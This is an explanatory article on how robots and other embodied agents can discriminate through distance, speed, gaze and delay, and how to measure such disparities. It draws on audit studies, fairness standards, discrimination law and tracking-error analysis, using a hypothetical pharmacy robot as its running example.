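# Measuring discrimination in the physical behaviour of robots and other embodied agents

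## How a machine can discriminate without saying anything

An embodied agent is a machine that acts on people through movement, timing, gaze or voice. Examples include service robots, driverless vehicles and voice agents, whose tone and pauses affect the listener. Research on unfair machines has mostly dealt with software that recognises, ranks or scores people. In *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, the first survey of fairness in robots that learn, Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) found that the subject had been little explored. Yet a robot can serve everyone and still treat some people worse, by keeping farther away from them, looking at them less or hurrying them through. People notice such behaviour. In *Humanoid Factors*, a design framework for human-shaped robots, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's posture, gaze and manner of approach must be easy to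 read, even if its face is not realistic.

An imaginary reception robot in a pharmacy greets every customer, drives up to them, asks what they need and fetches the order. But it stops on average 108 cm from customers who wear a headscarf and 100 cm from everyone else. A customer who comes in once has nothing to compare her distance with, and the pharmacy's sales records don't show the extra 8 cm.

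An encounter lasts from when the agent detects a person until they part. In the pharmacy, it begins when the robot's sensors detect a customer at the door and ends when she turns away with her order. The trajectory is a record of positions, speeds or other quantities throughout the encounter, such as the distance between robot and customer measured ten times a second. The stopping distance is a single number taken from the trajectory. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it perceives. Engineers may write the policy by hand or let the robot learn it, and it can produce the 8 cm without containing any instruction about headscarves.

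The headscarf is the group cue, meaning whatever signals group membership to the agent. Elsewhere the cue may be a face, an accent, a wheelchair or a name. The robot has access only to the cue, so a woman who has tied a scarf over her hair against the rain may get the extra distance too. A behavioural disparity is a systematic difference in how the agent behaves towards different groups. Stopping distance also varies from one visit to the next with the length of the queue or a pram in the way, so a gap of 8 cm over ten visits might be an accident. The disparity is the gap between the group averages that would persist if the visits went on indefinitely.

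### Service refused and service given coldly

Social psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Hebl, Foster and colleagues (2002) distinguish two forms of it in *Formal and Interpersonal Discrimination*. Formal discrimination concerns hiring, promotion, access and the distribution of resources, while interpersonal discrimination concerns nonverbal behaviour, tone of voice and some of what people say during an interaction. Laws and company rules often forbid the formal kind, but no law sets how much one person must smile at another. A pharmacy robot that refused to fetch a prescription would discriminate formally. The extra 8 cm, if it is discrimination at all, is interpersonal.

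Hebl and colleagues tested the distinction in shops in a large Texan mall area. Eight male and eight female students each applied for work at up to six shops, wearing a hat that read either "Gay and Proud" or "Texan and Proud". The researchers assigned the hats at random and trained the applicants to put them on without seeing the words, so that nobody would act more stiffly in one hat than in the other. Each applicant asked the same four questions from memory: whether there were any openings, whether they could fill in an application, what the work would involve and whether they could use the bathroom. A hidden recorder taped the conversation. The researchers excluded seven visits in which applicants saw their hats in a mirror or a glass door, which left 84 visits, 41 with the "Gay and Proud" hat and 43 with the "Texan and Proud" hat.

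| Measure | "Gay and Proud" | "Texan and Proud" | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer said jobs were available | 43% | 56% | .35 |
| Employer allowed an application | 60% | 71% | .32 |
| Employer called back | 12% | 19% | .42 |
| Employer allowed use of the bathroom | 51% | 56% | .84 |
| Length of conversation | 4 min 5 s | 6 min 23 s | < .04 |
| Words spoken to the applicant | 169 | 257 | < .04 |
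| Negativity, applicant's rating (1 to 9) | 3.84 | 2.94 | < .01 |
| Negativity, independent coders' rating (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 4.01 | < .03 |

The p value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the hat made no difference, and researchers conventionally treat values below .05 as evidence that it did. None of the four formal measures in the upper half of the table has a p value below .05. But conversations were about a third shorter for applicants in the gay hat. On average, the hat accounted for 9% of the variation in the interpersonal measures and 0.6% of the variation in the formal ones.

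The upper half of the table does not prove equal treatment. All four gaps run against the gay hat, and the callback rates amount to about five callbacks with that hat and eight with the other. A study would need roughly 400 visits with each hat to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between callback rates of 12% and 19%. To check whether their yes-or-no measures were just less sensitive than the others, Hebl and colleagues reduced the interpersonal measures to "high" and "low" and ran the analysis again. The hats still differed (p = .035). The interpersonal gap was clearly easier to detect, but whether there was also a formal gap remains open.

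The interpersonal evidence is also uneven. Conversation length and word count are more reliable measures than the coders' impressions of negativity, because they need little judgement, and the coders' timings agreed almost perfectly. The reported means for negativity differ by 0.39 points, against a standard deviation of about 1.4. In 61 conversations, that difference would give a p value nearer .3 than .03. The article's own table of correlations gives .25 for the link between hat and coded negativity.

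It is also unclear what the hat signalled, since employers may have reacted to public activism rather than homosexuality, as Hebl and colleagues acknowledge. The headscarf in the pharmacy is also ambiguous. It can indicate a religion or an ethnic background, and a camera may detect only an unfamiliar head outline.

The more negative the applicants found an employer, the less they believed that the employer wanted to hire them (a correlation of −.50). Those negativity ratings were much more weakly correlated with actual callbacks (−.23). Some of that difference may arise because applicants rated both the employer's negativity and its interest in hiring them on one questionnaire. Still, a pharmacy customer who takes a robot's distance as unwillingness to help may leave without asking her second question, so the robot's manner can affect the service she receives.

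### What a colder manner does to the person who receives it

Word, Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *The Nonverbal Mediation of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in Interracial Interaction*, had examined that sequence in job interviews almost three decades earlier. In their first experiment, White interviewers who did not know the purpose of the study questioned trained Black and White applicants. The interviewers showed the Black applicants less "immediacy", or behaviour that brings people closer together. Its components are physical distance, forward lean, eye contact and shoulder angle, according to *Word, Zanna, & Cooper*, a University of Oregon course summary. The interviewers kept a greater distance from the Black applicants, stumbled over their words more often with them, and gave them shorter interviews.

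The first experiment alone does not establish that the interviewers' manner did any harm, so the second tested this with White applicants only. Trained White interviewers gave them either the colder treatment that Black applicants had received in the first experiment or the treatment that White applicants had received. Judges rated the applicants who got the colder treatment as less adequate and more nervous. Those applicants also placed themselves farther from the interviewer, and they thought the interviewer less adequate and less friendly. Since every applicant was White and the experiment varied the interviewers' manner, the manner caused the difference in performance.

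A small physical difference can matter more than its size suggests because it can change how the other person behaves. An interviewer who sits back and cuts the conversation short gets a worse interview, and can then cite it as a reason not to hire. In the pharmacy, a customer might say less to a robot that stands farther away and leave with fewer questions answered, and the records would list her as needing little help. However, Word and colleagues varied distance, speech errors and interview length together, so their result gives no estimate of the effect of distance by itself, let alone of an 8 cm difference.

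Later work has found the effect to be smaller, but still present. Jussim, in *The Less Than Extraordinary Power of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, argues that the classic experiments never showed such effects to be powerful or widespread. The average effects Jussim collects range from 0.06, for teachers' expectations and pupils' IQ, to 0.52, for military officers and their trainees, which the chapter calls small to moderate. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), a summary of Jussim's book, concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". Babbitt, Toosi and colleagues, in *Dyadic Interracial Interactions*, pooled 108 samples with 12,463 participants and found small differences between same-race and mixed pairs in attitudes, emotions, observed behaviour and performance.

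The interviewer's aim also changes the outcome. In the simulated job interviews of *When Interviewers Desire to Confirm Negative Expectations*, interviewers who expected little of an applicant but wanted an accurate picture questioned the applicant more thoroughly, which weakened the effect of their expectations. Those who wanted to confirm a low expectation asked few questions, and their applicants performed relatively poorly. These interviewers were also warmer towards the applicants, so a study that measured only warmth would have recorded favourable treatment.

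The most persuasive evidence from working life comes from a French grocery chain where cashiers worked under different managers on different days, on a nearly random schedule. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016) measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how fast a person responds. Under biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers, while majority cashiers showed no such change. The two groups performed equally well on average, but minority cashiers did better on days with unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues' explanation is that biased managers seem to interact less with minority workers, who then put in less effort. The study covered 34 stores, according to NBER's *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017),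 which makes it a much broader test than a laboratory interview.

Overall, the evidence supports a real effect that is usually small and depends on the setting. Even a small effect is concerning in a machine. A job applicant meets different interviewers, and a friendly interview may follow a cold one. But a pharmacy chain may run the same policy on all its robots, in which case a customer in a headscarf gets the same 8 cm difference at every branch, on every visit.

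### Where a machine gets such behaviour

Even in people, distance is poor evidence of hostility. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002), in *Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction*, found that White participants' self-reported racial attitudes predicted bias in what they said to a Black partner. Implicit bias, which people do not report, has tended to go with less friendly nonverbal behaviour. But *The Space Between Us*, a set of four studies, found that neither explicit nor implicit prejudice predicted how far White participants kept from Black conversation partners, although the fear of appearing racist did increase the distance. So people can keep the same distance out of dislike or out of anxiety about seeming to feel dislike, and a robot can keep it without feeling either. Explaining the robot's behaviour requires finding out how its policy came to depend on the cue.

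A robot can discriminate through its perception. If its detector misses some people or locates them less reliably, a cautious robot may brake earlier for them. Londoño and colleagues explain that training on data that misrepresent the population favours the groups with the most examples and reduces accuracy for the rest.

Robots can also learn to discriminate by imitation. Engineers often train them on demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues list the ability to learn from large volumes of recorded human activity as an advantage of human-shaped robots. Those recordings include the distances people keep from one another. If the pharmacy's robot had learned to approach customers by copying staff who stood back from women in headscarves, it would have learned to stand back from them too. Deleting the group label from the data does not prevent this. Londoño and colleagues point out that a navigation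 model trained on human trajectories can encode gender even when people looking at those trajectories could not tell men from women.

A third route is the language model that some robots use to plan their actions. A stereotype in the model's training text may lead it to choose a more guarded approach for some customers, even though the robot never voices the stereotype to them. The three routes can also combine, and an observer can't tell from the 8 cm alone which of them produced it.

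### The steps of a measurement

Finding out whether the pharmacy robot treats customers differently takes five steps, in this order.

1. Choose the difference that counts. The investigators decide before they see any data which quantity matters, such as stopping distance or waiting time, how large a gap would be of concern, and what could justify one.

2. Record it. Cameras or the robot's own sensors turn each encounter into a trajectory, and a fixed rule turns the trajectory into a number, for instance the distance at the moment the robot first comes to a halt.

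3. Assign the group cues. Ordinary customers who wear headscarves may happen to come at busier hours, when the robot has less room. An audit experiment removes such differences by sending in testers, people who play a scripted part, and drawing lots for who wears a headscarf on which visit. The hats in Texas did the same job.

4. Test the difference. The investigators compare the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce, given how much the robot's stopping distance varies and how many separate testers and visits they have.

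5. Add up over time. A customer who collects a prescription every month has twelve encounters a year. Her return is the sum of the benefits or costs she receives over all of them, and while the 8 cm merely recurs, lost minutes and unanswered questions accumulate.

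## Which differences in behaviour count as discrimination

Whether the pharmacy robot's extra 8 cm is discrimination depends on what equal treatment means, and robotics has no settled definition. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring fairness in service robotics* that a computer scientist may ask whether an algorithm processes everyone's data equally, a sociologist whether a system perpetuates inequality, and a lawyer whether it respects individual rights. Three main standards apply to physical behaviour: the same behaviour for everyone, the same effect on everyone, and the same behaviour for people with the same relevant needs. Investigators can write each standard as a quantity to estimate.

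### Equal metres, equal effects and equal needs

Let Y be the robot's stopping distance, and let G be 1 for customers who show the group cue and 0 for everyone else. E stands for the average over an unlimited number of visits, and the vertical bar means "among". The same-behaviour standard holds, on average, if this difference is zero:

E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0]

The same-effect standard replaces Y with U, which is what the behaviour does to the person. U might be a comfort rating, the risk of a collision or the minutes until the customer has her order (over many visits, it becomes the return):

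E[U | G = 1] − E[U | G = 0]

The same-needs standard compares only people who have the same relevant need N, such as the space they require to turn round. The difference must be zero at every level n of that need:

E[Y | G = 1, N = n] − E[Y | G = 0, N = n]

Suppose three customers come to the pharmacy. One uses a wheelchair that needs 150 cm to turn, so she may hit a robot that stops 100 cm away. One is a child who may dart forward. The third is an adult on foot. The standards then call for different stopping distances:

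| Standard | Wheelchair user | Child | Adult on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 100 cm | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| Same effect (equal risk of collision) | 150 cm | 130 cm | 100 cm |
| Same needs (turning space only) | 150 cm | 100 cm | 100 cm |

No robot can meet the standards in all three rows. Under the same-effect standard, equalising one effect can also make another unequal. At 150 cm, the wheelchair user is as safe as the other adult, but her visit takes longer because she has to roll forward to take her bag. Investigators therefore have to specify which effect they want to equalise.

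The same-needs standard depends on which needs are listed. If the list includes only turning space, the child should get the same distance as the adult, but adding sudden movement would give the child more room. A careless list can also hide discrimination. If the pharmacy could list "wears a headscarf" as a need for distance, the 8 cm difference would no longer count as discrimination. Investigators should therefore settle the list before they see the data. The headscarf is an easier case than the wheelchair because wearing one doesn't create a need for more room, so people whose other needs are the same should get the same distance.

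### Average, conditional and causal differences

The 8 cm is an average difference: the mean distance for customers in headscarves minus the mean for everyone else. A conditional difference compares customers who came in the same circumstances X, which might be the hour, the length of the queue or the free floor space:

E[Y | G = 1, X = x] − E[Y | G = 0, X = x]

The two can differ considerably. Suppose the robot stops closer to everyone in busy hours because it has less room, and that two-thirds of visits by customers in headscarves fall in those hours, compared with one-third of other customers' visits.

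| | Quiet hours | Busy hours | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headscarf | 116 cm | 104 cm | 108 cm |
| No headscarf | 104 cm | 92 cm | 100 cm |
| Difference | 12 cm | 12 cm | 8 cm |

At any given hour, the robot stops 12 cm farther from customers in headscarves than from other customers. The average difference across all hours is smaller because customers in headscarves come more often at hours when the robot stops close to everyone.

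Conditioning can also conceal a disparity. If the pharmacy chain set its robots to keep farther from all customers in districts where many women wear headscarves, investigators who compared customers only within each branch would find no gap. A circumstance may explain a difference without justifying it, so they should report the average difference as well as the conditional one.

The causal effect of the group cue answers a narrower question: what would the robot have done if the same customer, on the same visit, had left her headscarf at home? If Y(1) is the stopping distance with the headscarf and Y(0) the distance without it, the average causal effect is:

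E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe both distances on one visit. The 12 cm gap equals the causal effect only if, within quiet hours and within busy hours, the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the robot's behaviour. If customers in headscarves push prams more often, part of the gap may be due to the prams. Randomly assigning who wears the headscarf removes this problem. Random assignment works less well for wheelchairs, because a wheelchair both signals group membership and affects how much space the customer needs. It is better to compare wheelchair users with customers whose prams need as much room to turn.

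### Why the customer's later movements stay out of the comparison

A robot that stays farther from customers in headscarves may be respecting their choice to stand farther back, but only if they did so before the robot did anything.

Suppose the robot stops 100 cm from customers who stand still and 116 cm from customers who step back. It brakes abruptly when it detects a headscarf, and half of those customers step back in surprise. It approaches everyone else smoothly, and none of them step back. The average distance is therefore 108 cm for customers with headscarves and 100 cm for the others. If the engineer compares only customers who stood still, the average is 100 cm for both groups. But the robot's abrupt braking caused the whole 8 cm gap, so this adjustment removes the effect the investigators were looking for.

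Adjusting for customers' later movements can also create a gap that the robot did not cause. Customers who stand still when a robot brakes in front of them are probably bolder than average, while those who stand still during a smooth approach are typical. Comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the headscarf with the effect of boldness.

People do respond in this way, as Word, Zanna and Cooper's applicants did when interviewers treated them coldly. Investigators should therefore adjust only for circumstances they recorded before the robot began to act, such as the queue or the customer's walking speed at the door. Even the speed at the door is suspect for regular customers, because someone the robot treated coldly last month may come in more warily today.

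### How much preferred distance varies

The engineer could still argue that some groups like more space, and that the same-effect standard then requires a greater distance for them. Preferences do differ. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, showed 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures on a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being one of the figures and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. The average distance was 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for a close person.

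Preferred distances differed significantly between countries, but a single ranking from reserved to close would mislead. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers, but according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017), they were among those who wanted the least from people they knew well. The Romanian sample also had only 56 people, eight of them men. Participants in warmer countries preferred to be nearer to strangers but farther from the people they were closest to.

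Group membership is a poor guide to any one person's preference. Women in the 42 countries wanted on average 3.67 cm more distance from strangers than men did, but individuals vary far more than that. In *An Investigation Into Interpersonal and Peripersonal Spaces of Chinese People*, the comfortable distance from a person in front averaged 73.9 cm with a standard deviation of 18.6 cm. If preferences towards strangers vary about as much and follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman wants more space than a randomly chosen man only about 56% of the time. The direction of the difference is also uncertain. In *Loneliness predicts a preference for larger interpersonal distance within intimate space*, men preferred the larger distances, and Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies found the same.

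Averages also go out of date. Croy, Heller and colleagues compared surveys from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that preferred distances had risen by 54% worldwide. A robot using national averages from 2017 would have been wrong in every country by 2021. All these figures also concern distance from other people, which many participants marked on paper, so they don't establish how near a customer wants a machine to come.

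### Adapting to the group or to the person

Adapting behaviour to a person's group makes most sense where a mistake could kill and the agent has no time to get to know the person. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a driverless car that brakes earlier for children and seniors. One AI model describes the image from the car's front camera. A second uses the description and the recorded movements to infer whether the pedestrian will give way and whether they are a child, an adult or a senior. If the pedestrian seems unlikely to give way, the car brakes, using threshold distances that are 1.4 times as long for children and 1.2 times as long for seniors as for adults. The hardest braking starts 4.68 m from an adult and 6.55 m from a child.

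Pu and colleagues simulated 60 scenarios for each age group and counted a conflict whenever the car came within two seconds of a collision. With the same distance thresholds for every group, there were 10 conflicts with children, 11 with seniors and 2 with adults, so children and seniors were much less safe than adults. The longer thresholds cut conflicts to 4 for children and 5 for seniors, while conflicts with adults stayed at 2.

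This is stronger evidence for braking early than for adjusting braking to a pedestrian's age. All the simulated pedestrians followed the simulator's default walking rules, so the experiment did not test whether real children move less predictably. Adults might also have benefited from longer braking thresholds. The car also has to estimate age from an image, and if it classifies a tall twelve-year-old as an adult, the child loses the extra margin.

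The argument for group rules is weaker in social settings. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) examines a navigation model whose inputs include a person's gender, coded 0 for men and 1 for women. The model assigns each person a zone in which the robot may interact with them, and its rules never allow the nearer zone for women. The model also learns from people's reactions, but these change only its estimate of how familiar the person is, so no amount of feedback from women would bring the robot closer to them. The rules turn an average difference of a few centimetres in women's preferred distance into a fixed limit for every woman. Hurtado and colleagues add that women who want more space from people may not want it from robots.

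They consider it acceptable for a robot to move at a different speed near older adults, who differ physically from younger people, but not to do so on the basis of race. Their test is whether the difference has a fair reason, which leaves open what makes a reason fair. The same-needs standard gives a usable answer. A robot can observe that someone walks slowly and needs it to adjust its speed, but a person's race creates no need for a particular speed.

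Imitating people does not guarantee fair behaviour either, as Hurtado and colleagues conclude for robot navigation. In one common method, inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm estimates the rewards under which recorded human paths would have been good choices, and the robot then learns to maximise those rewards. If people in the recordings avoid members of some group, the estimated rewards will reflect that, and the better the robot learns them, the more closely it will reproduce the avoidance. Hurtado and colleagues also note that some people are missing from the recordings. A robot that has never encountered someone with a movement impairment may mispredict that person's path and get in the way.

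As a remedy, Hurtado and colleagues propose that a robot keep a log of its encounters after deployment. Software would group encounters with similar behaviour, check whether the groups match characteristics such as race or gender, and penalise the robot in further training if the match exceeded a threshold. They work through imagined cases, such as a cleaning robot in a shopping mall, rather than trials. The check would detect only an association, so somebody would still have to decide which differences are justified. For example, it would flag the extra turning room given to wheelchair users as well as the extra 8 cm given to people in headscarves.

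The robot could instead adapt to the individual. It would approach every customer in the same way, then slow down if she walks slowly or stop sooner if she leans back. It could also ask her what she prefers. Because people within a group differ widely, this should suit more customers than any rule about groups. But it brings back the problem of later movements. Suppose the robot brakes abruptly for customers who wear headscarves, and one of them steps back. If the robot treats that step as a preference and keeps its distance on her next visit, it mistakes the effect of its own unequal treatment for her wishes. Individual adaptation is fair only if the robot starts by behaving the same way towards people with the same needs, and then responds in the same way to the same reaction. A fast-moving car has no time to adapt like this, so a cautious default for everyone is safer than waiting for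 a signal.

### What the law forbids

British, EU and US law distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race. Roughly speaking, a direct claim concerns the causal effect of the cue to that characteristic. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good enough justification.

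Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion and sex. A business can justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but it has no such general defence for race or religion. Besides refusal of service, the Act covers a provider that fails to serve someone in the way it usually serves the public, or that subjects a customer to "any other detriment" (quoted in EdLaw's *Reasonable adjustments, services and schools*). A customer in a headscarf could therefore bring a claim over the robot's manner, although a court would have to accept that 8 cm is less favourable treatment. The child could not claim age discrimination, because the rules on age in services protect only adults.

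EU directives on goods and services cover racial or ethnic origin and sex, but leave religion, age and disability to national law. Within those limits, they can apply to how a service is provided. In the leading case, which concerned distance, an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district and at 1.70 metres elsewhere, according to University College Cork's *C-83/14 CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia*. The district had electricity, but residents could not read their meters. The company argued that people had been tampering with the meters. A shopkeeper who was not Roma herself complained.

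In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered both the inconvenience and the "offensive and stigmatising effect" of placing electricity meters high up in a mostly Roma district. The practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because most residents were Roma, and otherwise it needed an objective justification (EU Law Analysis, 2015). *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, an account by Open Society Foundations, the organisation behind the litigation, presents the judgment as ruling out any justification. The court's own press summary was more guarded, calling the practice seemingly disproportionate (European Court of Justice, 2015), and the final decision lay with the Bulgarian court. The company agreed to lower the meters before that court ruled. The judgment matters for measurement because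 everyone in the district had the same high meters, so a comparison of neighbours would have found no difference, like the comparison within branches of the pharmacy.

US federal law covers the manner of service less reliably. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 guarantees "full and equal enjoyment" of hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment without discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin, but it omits most shops. Section 1981, a civil rights statute of 1866, covers purchases anywhere, but only prohibits intentional racial discrimination. Since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the customer has to prove that she would have fared better if she had been of another race. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1981 covers rude service. In *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003), one court ruled against a Hispanic customer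 whom a cashier had abused with racial slurs, because she had completed her purchase. In *Christian v. Wal-Mart* (2001), another adopted a test that includes service in a "markedly hostile manner". An extra 8 cm would probably not meet either test. A pharmacy that takes federal health funding also falls under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

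The law most clearly rejects the same behaviour towards everyone as the standard when it deals with disability. The British Act allows businesses to treat disabled people more favourably than others, and it requires reasonable adjustments when a business's usual practice would put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Service providers must plan these adjustments before a particular customer arrives. The Act also forbids unfavourable treatment because of something that results from a disability, unless the provider can justify it or could not reasonably have known of the disability. A robot that skips customers who take up too much of the aisle could break that rule by skipping a wheelchair user.

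The Americans with Disabilities Act covers pharmacies and requires them to make reasonable modifications to their practices. EU law imposes no general duty of this kind on shops, but the European Accessibility Act sets requirements for certain products and services, including ticket machines and online shopping. A robot that stops exactly 100 cm from everyone could break British or American law if a wheelchair user has no room to turn. Investigators need to measure whether she can reach her order and leave as easily as other customers.

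## Turning recordings into measures of distance, speed and delay

To measure that the pharmacy robot stopped 108 cm from a customer, software has to find her in the recording, follow her through it, place her and the robot on a floor map, and identify when the encounter began and ended. Each step may fail more often for some groups than for others, and the measured gap between groups would then reflect measurement errors as well as the robot's behaviour.

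### From a recording to positions on the floor

A detector marks the people in a camera image, usually by drawing a box around each one. Some detectors instead use data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A tracker then links each person's boxes across images. *JRDB* (Martín, Patel and colleagues, 2019) provides 64 minutes of camera and lidar recordings from a robot among people, with a benchmark for detection and tracking.

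Trackers often lose a person and then count her as somebody new. One test video in *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with canes, walkers and wheelchairs, contains 35 true identities, but fifteen combinations of detector and tracker produced between 407 and 1,543. A broken track splits one encounter into several, and a customer whose track starts late seems to have waited less than she did. Investigators should therefore check by eye that each encounter has a single track.

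With a calibrated camera, software can convert the point where a person's feet touch the floor into floor coordinates. If the camera hangs 3 m above the floor and a customer is 5 m away, measured along the floor, software that treats a point 10 cm above the floor as the point of contact will place her 17 cm too far from the camera. A wheelchair user's feet may rest about that high, so this error could affect wheelchair users on every visit but rarely affect people on foot. A depth camera or a pair of cameras at different angles can avoid the error by also measuring height.

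The robot's and camera's clocks also have to be synchronised. If they differ by a tenth of a second, the recorded position of a robot moving at 0.6 m/s will be off by 6 cm, which is almost as much as the disparity.

The robot's own log is a poor guide to when things happened. Suppose a customer raises her hand, the robot detects this four seconds later, and it starts to move two seconds after that. The log shows a delay of two seconds, but she waited six. An independent recording should mark when the customer makes the request. It should also start every encounter at the same place, such as where a customer comes within range of the robot's sensors.

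### Six measures

Let r(t) and p(t) be the positions of the robot's centre and the person's centre at time t. If both count as circles, let c be the sum of their radii. The free distance between them is:

d(t) = ‖p(t) − r(t)‖ − c

The double bars stand for the length of the straight line between the two centres. The encounter runs from t₀ to t₁, and the recording has one measurement every Δ seconds. Voice and gaze need measures of their own, but these six cover distance, speed and delay:

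| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance | The minimum of d(t) between t₀ and t₁ |
| Stopping distance | d(s), where s is the first moment from which the robot's speed stays below 5 cm/s for half a second |
| Time within radius R | Δ × the number of measurements with d(t) < R |
| Approach speed at distance D | r′(a) · (p(a) − r(a)) / ‖p(a) − r(a)‖, where a is the first moment with d(t) ≤ D |
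| Time to collision | The time until contact if both continued in a straight line at their present speeds |
| Delay | Time of the first response − time of the request |

The 5 cm/s and the half-second are examples. Investigators can choose other values if they fix them in advance and use the same ones for everyone. A circle represents a wheelchair user less well than it does some other people, because a wheelchair extends farther forward than sideways, so investigators should measure d(t) to the chair's actual outline.

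In the formula for approach speed, r′ is the robot's velocity, and the product gives the component of that velocity directed towards the customer. The formula excludes the customer's own walking speed, so walking briskly towards the robot does not increase its measured approach speed.

Time to collision does depend on both parties. Let x = p − r be the position of the person relative to the robot, and w her velocity relative to the robot's. The circles touch after τ seconds, where ‖x + wτ‖ = c. Solving for the earlier of the two times gives:

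τ = [−x·w − √((x·w)² − ‖w‖²(‖x‖² − c²))] / ‖w‖²

If the customer and the robot are 2.4 m apart and heading straight for each other at 1 m/s and 0.6 m/s, τ is 2.4 / 1.6 = 1.5 seconds. If they are moving apart, or if the expression under the root is negative, they will not collide and τ is infinite. The usual measure is the smallest τ in the encounter. Infinite values can't be averaged, so investigators can instead report the share of encounters in which the smallest τ is below a limit, as Pu and colleagues did with a limit of two seconds.

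Delay data have a similar gap, because some requests never get a response. Leaving those requests out would understate the delay most for the group the robot ignores most. It is better to report the share of unanswered requests alongside a median delay that treats each unanswered request as having a longer delay than any answered one.

### What social navigation benchmarks already compute

Most of these measures are standard in research on social navigation, which studies how robots should move among people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends the smallest distance to a human, the smallest time to collision, the robot's speed, and "space compliance", the share of the path on which the robot is closer than a set threshold. The list includes the time taken to complete a task but not the delay between a request and the robot's first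 response.

The same name can refer to different quantities. In the guidelines, space compliance measures how much of its path the robot spends too close, with a threshold of 0.5 m. In *SONG* (2026), a simulated benchmark, "personal space compliance" is the share of steps on which the robot stays at least 0.5 m away, so a high score is good. The personal zone ends at 0.45 m in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), but at 1.2 m in the anthropologist Edward Hall's scheme, which other benchmarks use. The guidelines sensibly ask researchers to state their thresholds and publish whole distributions as well as averages.

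Some conventions could hide a disparity. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation* computes its social measures only for runs where the robot reaches its goal. If a robot got stuck more often near wheelchair users, the measures would omit its worst encounters with them. Many benchmarks, including those in *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), report the share of time in each zone rather than the seconds. A robot that spends 10 of 40 seconds close to one customer and 5 of 20 seconds close to another scores 25% both times, although it hurried the second customer. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) suggests that the comfortable radius may depend on location and culture. If investigators chose a different radius for each group, they would build a group difference into the measure.

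In *RESONATE*, the most thorough recent test with a real robot, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran eight versions of a robot's control software through eight situations, such as passing someone in a corridor, with five runs of each combination, or 320 in all. Ten motion-capture cameras recorded the positions of the robot and the participants to within millimetres. When the robot overtook a person, the average smallest distance was 0.23 m with one version and 0.93 m with another. These averages are rough because each comes from only five runs, but the 70 cm gap suggests that a software update halfway through an audit could obscure a disparity of 8 cm.

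Trepella and colleagues break their results down by software and situation, not by group of people. With 30 participants, all aged 20 to 40 and 76% of them male, they had little scope to compare groups. None of the measures in the other benchmarks compares groups either, although researchers have compared distances by group in recordings of human pedestrians in New York and Berlin. Some of the data needed to do this for robots exists. *JRDB-Social* (2024) adds annotators' perceptions of the gender, age and race of the people in Martín and colleagues' recordings.

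Distance is also an imperfect measure of comfort. In narrow spaces, a robot running the software that participants in *RESONATE* often rated highest spent much of its time within 0.45 m of them. A measured difference in distance therefore shows that a robot behaved differently, but investigators need ratings or other evidence to show that it affected people differently.

### How tracking errors create or hide a disparity

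Errors that average out to zero can still bias a measure. The smallest distance is the lowest of many measurements, so it tends to be the one where error shifted the person's recorded position furthest towards the robot. A noisier track therefore gives a smaller recorded minimum.

Suppose the pharmacy robot stands in front of a customer for two seconds while a camera measures the distance ten times a second. If the 20 errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest measurement will on average be 1.87 standard deviations below the true distance. Now suppose the tracker follows people in headscarves less steadily, with a standard deviation of 6 cm instead of 2 cm:

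| Customer | True distance | Standard deviation of errors | Average recorded minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No headscarf | 100 cm | 2 cm | 96.3 cm |
| Headscarf, same treatment | 100 cm | 6 cm | 88.8 cm |
| Headscarf, kept 8 cm farther away | 108 cm | 6 cm | 96.8 cm |

If the robot treats everyone equally, it appears to come 7.5 cm closer to customers in headscarves. With the real disparity of 8 cm, the recorded gap is only 0.5 cm. Real trackers smooth their output, which makes successive errors similar and reduces the bias without eliminating it. Longer encounters have the same effect as noisier ones, because a large error is more likely among 100 measurements than among 20.

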